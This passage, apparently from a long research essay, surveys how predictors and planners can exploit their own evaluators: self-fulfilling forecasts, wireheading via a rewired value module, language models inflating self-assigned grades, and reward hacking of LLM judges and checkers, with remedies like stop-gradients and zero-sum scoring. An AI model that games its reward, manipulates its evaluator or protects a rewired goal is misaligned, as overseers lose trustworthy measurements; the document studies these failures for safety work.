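These results all concern a predictor that chooses its report by considering what the report will cause. Engineers instead train most world models to fit records of past events. A forecast can't change those records, so this training doesn't reward a model for influencing events. Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives once the model's forecasts start to affect events.

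Demski argues in *Partial Agency* (2019) that learning tends to produce the harmless kind of predictor. He starts from the ordinary idea that we should change our beliefs when they don't match reality. He finds this odd, since a full optimizer would reduce the mismatch by changing either its beliefs or reality. He calls a system partially agentic if it leaves some of its ways of influencing things unused like this.

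Demski's explanation concerns how training assigns credit. Suppose part of a neural network distorts Monday's answer to make Tuesday's question easier. Monday's answer gets worse, so training weakens whatever produced it. On Tuesday, training strengthens everything that helps give the easy answer, including parts that did nothing to make it easy. Demski compares these parts to parasites, because they benefit from the manipulation without being weakened for it. The manipulative part therefore tends to lose influence. Reinforcement learning differs because it explicitly tracks how earlier actions affect later rewards.

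*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a very small problem. A learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each of which averages 0, so the best honest prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other will be exactly 0 next time. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the other number fully predictable next time, which lowers the total expected error if that number normally varies enough.

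As Demski's argument would suggest, learners trained with ordinary gradient descent (the usual method of small adjustments) did not use the opportunity. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners then often made the false prediction, even though the researchers had not changed the loss. The selection step compares learners after their earlier predictions have had time to take effect, so unlike gradient descent, it rewards learners for the effects of those predictions.

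This is good evidence that the training method matters, but the learners had only two numbers to adjust and could not reason about their own situation. Much of the argument over Demski's post was about systems that can reason this way. In the comments, Wei Dai suggested that training on past data could still produce a mesa-optimizer whose goal is a low value in the memory cell that stores the loss. It would answer questions well until it could overwrite the cell. Another commenter thought this unlikely, because such a goal requires a complicated model of the computer, and training should find simpler goals first. Wei Dai replied that with enough training and varied enough data, the simpler goals would score worse. Demski accepted that ignoring later effects may not be enough to stop a predictor from changing the world to fit its predictions.

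Another objection was that if a model could reason and was trying to maximize something simple about the whole future, it would work out for itself that it should use every channel it has. Demski did not dispute this, and claimed only that training can encourage partial agency as long as the rules of the game stay intact.

Demski also wrote a short story about the problem, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, in which a forecasting system is ostensibly set up to maximize accuracy. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* lists some of the story's problems. Stocks rise or fall because the system predicts they will, many people base their votes on its predictions, and it nudges the world towards being easier to predict.

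One question raised in reply to the parable is whether such a system would know that it was part of the world it was predicting. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, imagined a predictor that models things in detail only where doing so would improve its forecasts, and so might never model itself closely. His follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, adds that self-fulfilling prophecies could still arise if the system merely believed that superb predictors exist. For instance, a system that counts itself among the forecasters who are usually right might take its own draft forecast as evidence that the event will happen.

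Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence. It might search over possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. Outside pressure, such as population-based training or competition between companies, might select for influence. Developers might build it with a method that doesn't use gradients. Or a predictor trained entirely on historical data might be deployed in a setting where it has information that its predictions affect outcomes.

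This last way is the hardest to test for in advance. On historical data, "report what you believe" and "report whatever will score best" lead to the same answers, so a perfect record doesn't show which one the model has learned. This is another form of Garrabrant's point about the two standards.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

One remedy is to score only forecasts that could not have influenced anyone. A random device hides a small share of the forecasts before anyone sees them. The designers score the hidden forecasts against what then happens and give the others no score. Since no reader of a forecast can affect its score, the predictor gains nothing by choosing a forecast for its effect on readers. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this general approach, in which the predictor describes a world it cannot influence, and cite a 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rorke.

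The drawback is that the forecast describes what would happen if it were not published. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 15% if the newspaper prints nothing. The predictor reports 15%, the newspaper prints it, and by the formula above the chance drops to about 12.5%. That error is small, and the predictor did not choose it for any purpose. But when a forecast changes behaviour a great deal, knowing what would happen without it may be of little use.

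The method also wastes data. If the device hides one forecast in a thousand, 10,000 forecasts yield about ten scores. Inside an agent, the planner is the main user of the predictions, so when one is hidden the robot has to act without it. This is more tolerable when the robot is tidying a room than when it is driving a car. Hiding the forecast also doesn't block other channels of influence, such as the memory cell in Wei Dai's example. And if the designers ask several questions at once, they have to score each answer separately. Otherwise the predictor could slant an answer that people do read to make a hidden answer easier to get right.

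### Training without credit for influence

Another remedy lets people read every forecast but trains the predictor as though the forecast had not affected the outcome. Programmers can do this with a stop-gradient, which also keeps the training of Dreamer's actor and critic from changing its world model.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, explain the effect as a game between two parts of one predictor. One part chooses the report p that scores best given a belief q. The other part sets the belief to match what the report will lead to, so that q = f(p). Neither part can do better on its own once p = q = f(p), so the game's equilibria are exactly the fixed points. If the parts keep the same goals but the first part moves first and anticipates how the second will respond, the result is the score-maximizing report, which for the bank was a forecast of certain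 ruin.

The predictor is then honest, but nobody has chosen which fixed point it reaches. Suppose the newspaper's AI repeatedly replaces its forecast with the probability that the last one produced. A forecast that starts at 50% moves to 47.6% and continues down to 10%, while one that starts at 70% moves to 71.8% and continues up to 90%. Both final forecasts are accurate, but in the second case the bank has a 90% chance of failing. Treutlein and Hudson still prefer this to a predictor that picks its fixed point, because an arbitrary choice is less dangerous than one made in pursuit of the wrong goal. They add that it is safest to ask only about things the predictor can't influence, and next safest to ask questions that have a single, good fixed point.

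The protection is also easy to lose by accident. A designer who tunes the learning procedure by its total loss over a long run will favour versions that exploit their influence, just as population-based training did. Standard reinforcement learning methods also credit a report for everything that follows from it. Even telling an agent to count only its present reward can fail. In another test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent with this instruction plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It should always defect, but some learning algorithms learned to cooperate with their future selves.

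Krueger and colleagues proposed moving learners between many copies of the environment, so that a learner that makes a later question easier has left before it can benefit. This worked in their small tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had caused users' interests to drift earlier, faster and further. They built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows that the training method can make the problem worse, but not how bad the problem is in real recommenders.

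### Competition between predictors

A designer can also ask for conditional forecasts, which state what would happen under each action someone might take in response. This removes the influence through people's reactions, since each forecast assumes a particular reaction. However, a lone predictor can then steer the choice of action by giving false forecasts for the actions that nobody takes.

Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and to pay each one for its score minus the average score of the others. With two predictors and squared error, the first one's payoff is

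(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

where q is the true chance under the chosen action. The unpredictability term q(1 − q) is the same for both predictors, so it has cancelled out. If both are honest, each expects 0 whether the action leads to a 5% chance of dirt or a 60% chance. A predictor can then gain only by being more accurate than its rival, and steering people towards a predictable outcome is worth nothing.

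Hudson proves that, under a suitable rule for choosing actions, every equilibrium leads to the action that the decision-maker likes best, with an accurate forecast for that action. A separate theorem shows that only zero-sum scoring can achieve this. The simplest suitable rule takes the most favourable forecast given for each action and picks the action whose forecast is best. Decision-makers may find this rule hard to stick to when the forecasts conflict, because they must ignore the less favourable ones. With exactly two predictors, they can average the forecasts instead if their preferences meet a standard consistency condition.

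The main theorem assumes that every predictor has the true probabilities, so it doesn't cover the common case in which each has information that the others lack. Hudson also tested the scheme in a toy environment that rewarded manipulation. Predictors trained on the zero-sum score did not learn to manipulate. In predictors that had already learned to, training on this score reduced manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it.

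Prediction markets get part of the benefit by diluting each forecaster's influence. In Treutlein and Hudson's model, the market's forecast is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital. A trader with 1% of the capital can hardly move the market, so the trader's best strategy is to be nearly honest. If every trader is small, the market's forecast ends up close to a fixed point, though again nobody chooses which one. With a few large traders, the market's forecast can be wrong even when the small traders predict the outcome correctly.

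## Planners stronger than the evaluators that judge them

If one part of an agent proposes plans and another judges them, the judging part protects the agent only as long as it can recognize the bad plans that the proposing part finds. Engineers often improve the two at different rates, so the proposing part may start to find bad plans that the judging part misses. Prediction markets have a similar weakness, since a few rich traders can pull the forecast away from the truth even when everyone else has it right.

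Suppose the household robot's evaluator is right about nearly every plan but gives a perfect score to one bad plan in 1,000. A planner that looks at 10 bad plans has a 1% chance of coming across one of these errors. If the planner improves and looks at 10,000, the robot's makers have to cut the evaluator's error rate to one in a million to keep the chance at 1%.

### Three kinds of robustness to scale

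Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, asks whether a proposed AI design would stay safe, or at least fail gracefully, if its capabilities changed.

A design is robust to scaling up if it does not rely on the AI being too weak to do harm. Garrabrant suggests imagining that the AI actually maximizes whatever it is optimizing for. Suppose the robot's makers reward it for bare carpet and block the gap under the sofa, so that the easiest way to earn the reward is to put the toys in their box. A more capable robot may find a way to move the block.

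A design is robust to scaling down if it does not rely on the AI being powerful enough. Garrabrant's example is a system that predicts people's reactions and does only what the predicted people would approve of. This works if the predictions are perfect, but if they are poor and the system stacks many predicted people together, the errors can multiply until the system is optimizing for something that looks random.

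A design is robust to relative scale if it does not rely on its parts being similarly powerful. Garrabrant imagines one part that suggests plans and another, the verifier, that looks for problems in them. If the suggester improves and the verifier doesn't, the suggester may find plans that are optimized to exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

Garrabrant wrote the post to explain these terms, not to argue that every design must pass all three tests. He concedes that people may have to rely on systems that aren't very robust and be careful not to push them too far. He worries that AI may be early in its growth, so large differences in capability could appear quickly.

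### When the judge is the stronger part

A judge that is stronger than the planner causes a different problem, familiar from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN is a pair of networks that learn by competing. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates the probability D that each image is a real photograph. The discriminator learns to tell real photographs from generated images, while the generator learns from the discriminator's responses to its images.

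In the original version, the generator tries to lower log(1 − D). If the discriminator gets D by passing an internal score s through the usual S-shaped function, this loss changes with s at a rate of

| d log(1 − D) / ds | = D

The generator gets a useful signal when the discriminator is undecided and D, the probability it gives to an image being real, is 0.5. If the discriminator is 99.9% sure that the image is fake, D is 0.001 and the generator learns almost nothing about how to improve the image.

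*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proves that the generator's training signal vanishes as the discriminator approaches perfection. In an experiment that held the generator fixed and trained a new discriminator, the signal shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 steps. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) calls this a dilemma, because the generator gets inaccurate feedback if the discriminator is poor and hardly any if it is excellent.

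A common fix is to have the generator minimize −log D instead, which makes the rate 1 − D, or 0.999 in the example above. According to the survey *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), this reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, and makes training more prone to instability and oscillation.

This difficulty arises only when the planner learns from the evaluator. If the robot's evaluator just picks from a list of finished plans, a more accurate evaluator is simply better. But if the planner is still learning and every plan scores 0, the scores don't show which failed plan came closest to a clean room.

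### Five modules, one of which improves

Stuart Armstrong asked where in an AI its superintelligence would be located. He imagined an AI with five modules. One interprets evidence about the world, one suggests plans, one predicts their outcomes, one assigns values to those outcomes, and one makes the final decision. In this report's terms, the module that assigns values is an evaluator, and the modules that suggest plans and make the final decision together form the planner.

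A module with far more computing power may stop working properly. For example, a prediction module that relies on a rough model of what a human is might start finding humans everywhere and predict that rocks and waterfalls will answer questions. Armstrong expects most failures of this kind to leave the AI useless but not disastrous. The exception is a failure of the value module, which would leave an otherwise competent AI pursuing essentially random values.

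Armstrong was more concerned about modules that become excellent at their own tasks. The decision module picks the action with the highest rating. Suppose it becomes good at predicting these ratings, perhaps by using the prediction module or by testing hypothetical plans on the value module. It could then choose actions that lead the value module to give artificially high ratings in future, or that rewire the value module altogether. It would then have an incentive to protect the rewired module. He concluded that an agent whose utility function concerns the real world might still wirehead if one of its parts became more capable than the others.

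A decision module trained on the quality of its future decisions can learn to behave very differently from one trained only on the quality of its present decision. Suppose the robot can tidy honestly for a week and get a rating of 8 each day, or spend today rewiring its value module, which would earn it a 2 today and a 10 on each of the next six days. Training on the week's total favors rewiring, 62 to 56, while training only on today's rating favors tidying, 8 to 2.

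The reply answers Armstrong's story about rewiring, because that story depends on the decision module counting future ratings. It does not show that real systems will avoid the problem. Standard reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so designers would have to choose the safer rule deliberately, much as Dewey did with observation-utility agents. The reply also doesn't fix the value module's existing weaknesses. A decision module that maximizes only the current rating will still push the toys under the sofa if that is rated 9.3 and boxing them is rated 8.8.

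Armstrong also suggested that the other modules might steer the AI towards getting more resources so they could compute better estimates. The response was that the value module would rate any such plan, as it does every other plan. This is a fair objection, but it depends on the value module recognizing what the plan is for, which is harder if the module that proposed it has become much more capable.

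### Choosing with an evaluator and aiming at its output

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in two essays, the first written with Garrett Baker, that designers should avoid building a planner whose goal is to satisfy an evaluator. He calls the planner an actor and the evaluator a grader. Suppose people want diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, and they succeed in making an actor that wants only high grades. In Turner's view, this actor doesn't care about diamonds at all, and it would seek out a strange plan that gets an enormous grade because of a flaw in the grader.

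He illustrates this with two imaginary children. One cares about working hard at school, and the other cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be working hard. While the mother is cleverer than her child, both children behave well. Later, the second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that she unconsciously rates his plans higher if they involve spending time near the teacher. So he works a little less and spends more time near the gym teacher. As he gets smarter, he finds more flaws like this in his mother's judgement. The first child could find these flaws too, but has no reason to exploit them.

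Turner objects to agents that aim at their evaluator's output, not to every agent that contains an evaluator. You can use an evaluator without aiming at its output, for example by thinking of three things to do with your brother today and picking the one that sounds the most fun. But if your only goal in life were to carry out the plan that you would rate as the most fun, you would be happy with a plan that tricked you into rating it highly.

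One way to tell whether a planner treats the evaluator's score as evidence or as its goal is to point out a mistake in the evaluator. Suppose the household robot learns that its evaluator overrates rooms with toys under the sofa. If it uses the score as evidence of tidiness, it should mark down plans that leave toys there. If it is aiming at the score, it can use those plans as an easy way to get a high one.

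Turner is about 95% confident that people will not train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. He thinks this partly because simple goals don't seem to help. A grader that judges plans for petting dogs or playing noughts and crosses would have the same weakness if a superintelligent actor could search a huge range of real-world plans. He expects much less trouble when the actor has few actions to choose from, which fits nostalgebraist's point about a model that can only choose items to show a user.

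Rohin Shah accepted that a wide search for high scores will favour plans that the evaluator overrates, but asked what the alternative was. The child who cares about hard work is safe only because the story assumes that his mother gave him the right value. If she had missed slightly, he might have valued challenges instead, and enrolled in harder and harder courses while his grades got worse. Similarly, trainers who reward an AI for a picture of diamonds, thinking the diamonds are real, may end up with an AI that wants pictures. Shah thinks designers have to judge an AI's behaviour accurately to give it the right values, so they need a good evaluator either way. He added that the evaluator doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the agent can't exploit its errors, and that it could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself.

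Turner replied that an agent's values don't have to be perfect either. An agent that cares about diamonds will try to avoid plans that fool it, while one that cares about grades looks for them. Another participant in the debate pointed out that Turner's approach only requires giving the agent the right aim, whereas the other approach requires both making the agent aim at the grader and building a grader without exploitable flaws. After a long exchange with Shah, this participant agreed that it wasn't obvious which approach was more promising but still leaned towards Turner's. They both thought that being able to read a model's internal reasons for making a plan would help a great deal.

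The distinction seems right to me as far as it goes, but it protects an agent less than it first appears to.

A planner that searches widely enough will end up with plans that its evaluator overrates, whether or not the planner is aiming for a high score, as happened on the Wall task. Turner accepts this and recommends against searching over all possible plans. But as Shah pointed out, an agent that considers only two or three plans is no safer than the process that generated them.

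### Models that grade themselves

Turner's argument is about what a trained agent is trying to do. Training can also push a model towards high scores without the model aiming for them, most simply when the model sets its own score. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, opens with the conditions under which manipulating a measurement beats doing the task.

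Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action always makes the measured reward 1, and it is available in every state. Honest work earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1. The agent discounts each further step into the future by a factor γ. Manipulating the measurement at every step is then worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

Doing one step of honest work and then acting optimally is worth at most r + γ / (1 − γ). Manipulation is worth at least 1 − r more, however much the agent values the future. If honest work earns 0.9, for example, the difference is at least 0.1.

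This follows almost immediately from the assumptions, since no policy can do better than the maximum reward at every step. The assumptions are strong, because they imply that manipulation always succeeds and carries no penalty. The result describes the best possible policy, which training might not find.

Africa and Ting tested whether training finds it, using two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples under one of three conditions.

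| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. In the Selfgrade condition, inflation reached about 0.92 for summaries and about 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral also inflated its arithmetic grades, but still got 75% of the answers right.

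The Honest condition serves as a baseline because its models also graded themselves but gained nothing from a high grade. Their inflation was about 0.55 on summaries and close to zero or negative on the other two tasks. So control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92. Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from the scoring method, ROUGE, which compares a summary's wording with a reference summary. A decent summary in different words can score low, so a model that rates it highly isn't necessarily overconfident.

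The Selfgrade models predictably neglected the task, since their reward had nothing to do with it. But the experiment shows that small models can find this shortcut within a few hundred rounds, and that much of the inflation disappears when the grade no longer controls the reward. Africa and Ting warn that this change may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them.

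The experiment also shows that an evaluator can fail even when the planner hasn't become stronger than it. The same network did both jobs, and training reinforced whatever led to reward, including giving higher grades. This is another case of reward distorting a system's beliefs, here its grades rather than its predictions.

### Training against a separate judge

Developers more often use a separate judge. When no simple program can check an answer, they may have another language model decide whether it deserves a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in such judges and in automatic checkers, and concludes that how often errors occur matters less than whether the model in training can learn to cause them.

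Two experiments show how much more harm an evaluator's errors can do when a model can learn to exploit them. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and the model's test score still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. These errors were random, so the model could not learn to exploit them. In the other, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained a particular word. The model could learn to produce that word, and its accuracy ended up at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

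Which flaw will a model exploit first? Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple estimate. If a model produces N answers per training step, the expected number of rewards that a worthless type of answer earns is

N × p × f

where p is how often the model produces that type of answer and f is how often the judge accepts it. Suppose N is 256. An answer that the model gives 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns only about one if the model gives it 0.5% of the time. Training should therefore reinforce the first type sooner, even though the judge is worse at rejecting the other.

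Lyu and colleagues trained a small model against seven judges. The model learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the main runs, and each time it began with the type of answer that had the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that type in only six of those runs. However, the small model rarely gave such answers naturally, so the researchers had planted them in its earlier training. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where a worthless answer that the judge accepts is often the only one in its group to earn a reward.

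Their results also show why a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can mislead. One judge was 97.9% accurate, but the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model this judge was built from, when used as the judge, was 93.3% accurate and was exploited in only one of three runs. The more accurate judge was also more likely to accept certain worthless answers, which are rare until training makes them common.

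A stronger judge helps in some settings. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They had three more capable models check the judge's decisions. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

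When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the share rose by about the same amount. This is some evidence that a bigger planner does not always do more damage. Within this range, the quality of the judge and the length of training seem to have mattered more than model size.

Even the strong judge did not guarantee better answers. Judges shown the criteria preferred the trained model, while those not shown them preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the criteria mostly rewarded answers for what they included.

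A checker can fail in this way even when what it measures is measured accurately. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, had a model explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a request. They could calculate exactly which features of the request mattered. One of their checkers tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so citing extra features did not lower the score. The model learned to pad its explanations, and in one late example it cited eight features when three were enough. The checker's score reached 0.94, while the true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact measure instead raised true quality to 0.87.

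Another of their checkers tested only whether the model had named the right decision, which it nearly always had. In 137 of the 150 training steps, every answer got the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. In a GAN, a discriminator that is too strong also stops the generator from learning, but by rejecting everything it produces.

Developers can sometimes close a loophole once they know about it. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to approve bad work. Adding a style check stopped this. But Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested defences against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

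### Can the parts stay matched?

In a comment on Garrabrant's post, adamShimi questioned whether relative scale is as fundamental as the other two kinds of robustness. The commenter argued that there is no general reason to expect an agent's parts to differ much in power, especially if designers train them by the same method. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has raised a similar question about AIs that supervise other AIs. He asked why a mechanism that lets the planning AI handle new and complex situations wouldn't also help the supervisor.

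Some experiments support this. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) compares a frozen verifier with one trained alongside the model it judges. The frozen verifier made more and more errors as that model improved, while joint training reduced the errors and gave better results on all five benchmarks. In *CoVerRL* (2026), a single model that both answers questions and checks answers improved at both, but after 100 training steps it still rejected only about 40% of the wrong answers it gave fairly consistently.

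Training the two parts together doesn't guarantee that they will be equally strong, though. GANs are the standard example of two networks trained together by similar methods, yet one often overpowers the other. The judge's training signal also matters. The verifiers in these two studies learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas the Selfgrade models learned to give high grades. Turner adds that judging is not easier than proposing if the proposer knows how the judge works and is trying to fool it, and he doubts that making both parts smarter would change this.

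Another objection is that designers can measure how strong the planner is relative to the evaluator, so they don't need a system that works at every ratio. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 verifiers with 15 models that generated answers. The verifiers recognized most correct answers whichever model wrote them, but had more trouble spotting the errors of stronger models. Weaker models tended to make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which a verifier rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's. These tests used finished models, so they don't show how fast a verifier would fall behind during training.

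*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends measuring that by scoring each attempt twice, once with the verifier used in training and once with a panel of verifiers the robot's policy has never encountered. A policy that has really improved should do well with both. The panel can still be wrong if its members make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges gave only about as much information as two independent ones.

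Even an imperfect measurement can help designers decide when to stop training. On an outside medical benchmark, the model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The judge's own scores kept rising, so only the outside benchmark showed the decline. A designer who sees such a decline can stop training, improve the judge, or limit the planner's search, for instance by quantilizing. This is one way to follow Garrabrant's advice not to push a fragile system too far, but it requires a test that the planner hasn't already learned to game.

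## Subgoals handed to parts of an agent

A planner and an evaluator work on the same plans, but many agents divide the task itself, so that each part works on a smaller problem and never considers the whole. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the house-building agent in their example should not start a sub-agent that cares only about stairs.

Suppose a house has ten parts, such as the stairs, the kitchen and the roof, and there are 20 possible designs for each. An agent that compared whole houses would have 20¹⁰ of them to consider, or about 10 trillion. If it chooses each part separately, it compares only 200 designs. These separate choices are sure to add up to the best house if its value is a simple sum

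V = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + v₁₀(x₁₀)

where x₁ is the design of the first part and v₁(x₁) is what that design is worth whatever the rest of the house looks like. But stairs take up floor that other rooms could use. Say the house has 100 square metres of floor, and each square metre that the stairs leave free is worth 0.8 points.

| Staircase | Score as a staircase | Floor it takes | Value to the house |
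|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 6 | 4 m² | 6 + 0.8 × 96 = 82.8 |
| Ordinary | 8 | 6 m² | 8 + 0.8 × 94 = 83.2 |
| Grand | 10 | 15 m² | 10 + 0.8 × 85 = 78.0 |

A part that optimizes only the stairs picks the grand staircase, which raises the house's staircase score by 2 points but lowers its floor score by 7.2.

Demski and Garrabrant also give a more alarming example, in which an agent that wants to save the world starts a sub-agent that only tries to make money. The sub-agent might propose plans that look like ordinary ways to make money but would destroy the world to make more money.

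### Pointing back to the main goal

The obvious fix is the pointer that Demski and Garrabrant ask for, so that the part pursues good stairs only as part of a good house. But the value of a staircase depends on the rest of the house. If the stairs part looks for the best house to go with each of its 20 staircases, it has to consider 20 × 20⁹ houses, which is the original 10 trillion. The part is then designing whole houses itself, and the agent has saved no work by delegating the stairs.

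Simpler pointers exist, though each leaves something out. The house-builder could subtract 0.8 points from the stairs part's score for every square metre it uses. The three staircases then score 2.8, 3.2 and −2, so the part picks the ordinary one without needing any other information about the other rooms. This works because every square metre in the example is worth the same. If the stairs can also block the kitchen window, the part needs another number for daylight, and it again takes knowledge of the whole house to work out what these numbers should be.

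A simple limit, such as 6 square metres, also makes the part pick the ordinary staircase. If the next house is on a smaller plot, where floor space is worth 1.5 points per square metre, the steep staircase is best, but a part with the old limit still picks the ordinary one.

The parts could instead take turns, each improving its own design while the rest of the draft stays fixed. The stairs part then compares only 20 houses at a time. But the process can get stuck if moving the stairs to the back of the house helps only when the kitchen moves to the front, because neither part will make its change first.

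### Asking for the work and not for the evidence

The house-builder also has to check whether the part has done its job, and it can judge only by what it learns about the staircase. Demski and Garrabrant warned that a request to do the job can therefore turn into a request to make the job look done.

Suppose a good staircase has 14 even steps, and the house-builder always measures the bottom three. A part whose goal is to pass the inspection needs to get only those three right, whereas one whose goal is to build good stairs makes all 14 even. Measuring three steps at random is better, but a staircase with two uneven steps still passes 60% of the time. The house-builder could measure every step, but the more it checks, the less work it saves by delegating.

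People might hope that an AI they build to succeed them or act for them could learn their values. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this makes no sense for a part of an agent, because the part has to be smaller than the whole. They think aligning a part might not be that hard when people design it entirely, or when an AI deliberately sets a subgoal, provided the people or the AI know how to delegate well. They are more worried about parts that an agent finds by search.

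### Limits on time, method and output

Rohin Shah objected that this argument assumes the part optimizes a long-term goal without limit. When he writes a blog post, he just tries to write a good one, without thinking about how it serves his other goals. Yet he doesn't recheck every word or compress every sentence. This may be because his subgoal comes with a time limit, or because rechecking every word would be a new strategy, which he would first judge by his overall goals. An agent could likewise limit its parts' time, restrict their actions, or allow them to use only normal methods.

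Some working systems hand subgoals to their parts. *ScopeAct* (2026) describes an agent that operates a mobile phone. One part turns the user's request into an ordered list of subgoals and hands them one at a time to a second part, which chooses the actions. If the second part has not finished after 12 actions, the first part steps in. The first part also reviews the results and adds subgoals if something is missing.

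Limits like these prevent the more extreme behaviour. A stairs part with an hour and a catalogue won't try to buy the plot next door, but it can still choose the grand staircase from the catalogue in a minute. The grand staircase is a normal staircase, so a rule against unusual methods wouldn't prevent this. And 12 actions on a phone are enough to delete someone's photographs, so a designer has to limit what each action can do as well as how many there are. Shah's example also depends on his noticing when a strategy is new and checking it against his other goals, so an agent would need some part that does the same.

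The part should also stop when its subgoal no longer matters. If the client decides on a bungalow, a part with a limited task can stop, but a part that cared about stairs for their own sake would have a reason to argue for a second floor.

The stairs example supports nostalgebraist's point about narrow outputs, which engineers can enforce from outside the part. If the part can choose only between the steep and ordinary staircases, it can lower the house's score by at most 0.4 points, even if it is superhumanly clever.

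But many of today's agents put far fewer limits on how their parts communicate and act. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal AI agent in which a coordinating model delegates by writing a prompt in ordinary language, which a subagent then interprets. This is flexible, but whether the subgoal is specified correctly depends on how well the coordinator words the prompt. A stricter interface would fix in advance what each message can contain. A subagent that can reply in free text or run code has far more ways to affect the outcome than one that can only pick from a list.

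David Manheim responded to nostalgebraist's claim that these are everyday engineering problems. He said engineers can solve the regressional form of Goodhart's law by calculating the best estimate of the true value from the noisy measure, but only after someone has defined the true value. He added that mistakes about causes last until someone finds the correct model.

The stairs also illustrate his main reply, that making a part more capable doesn't fill in what its target leaves out. A more capable stairs part would find more comfortable staircases, but they would give it no information about the value of floor space. I think language models weaken this reply a little. A model trained on a lot of text about houses can take into account that people want room to live in, even if nobody mentions it, though it can't account for this client's grand piano unless someone passes that on.

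### What firms can teach

In the same discussion, one reader suggested looking for lessons in firms, which also divide their work among people who pursue only part of the overall goal. Shareholders try to align managers with their goals, managers do the same with their subordinates, and a middle manager with a private agenda can alter information on its way up or down.

Economists study such arrangements with principal-agent theory, in which a principal, such as an owner, delegates work to someone who may have other interests and know more about the job. The theory predicts trouble when the two want different things and the owner can't observe the work, and it helps in designing payments that reduce the trouble. But Manheim argued that these models assume the principal can express the goal as a good metric. The house-builder has trouble even before it delegates the work, because it has no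 short formula for what a staircase should do for the house.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) use a delivery company to describe how goals fit together. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, misaligned if it jeopardizes the other, and irrelevant if it does neither. A driver's wish to learn the guitar is irrelevant to the company's goals as long as the driver practices after work. The drivers' goals have to fit the company's, and one another's wherever their work overlaps. If one part of an agent designs a house's stairs and another designs its kitchen, both may need the same wall, even if each design would serve the house well on its own.

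A goal may stop being suitable within a day. If bad weather closes a road, for example, delivering a particular truckload on time and within budget may no longer be possible, and the company has to set a new goal. Chin and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which the more tightly a company controls its drivers, the less they can do about problems it didn't foresee. The house-builder faces the same trade-off when it decides how much freedom to give the stairs part.

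Unlike a single agent, a company can't directly change what its parts want, so it has to influence its drivers through rules and bonuses. The agent can choose its subsystems' subgoals freely, although Chin and colleagues note that choosing ones that serve the main goal still takes care. However, a company can rely on its drivers' common sense. It doesn't need to tell them not to drive through a garden to earn a punctuality bonus, while a software part may need that instruction.

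### A slow test behind the fast ones

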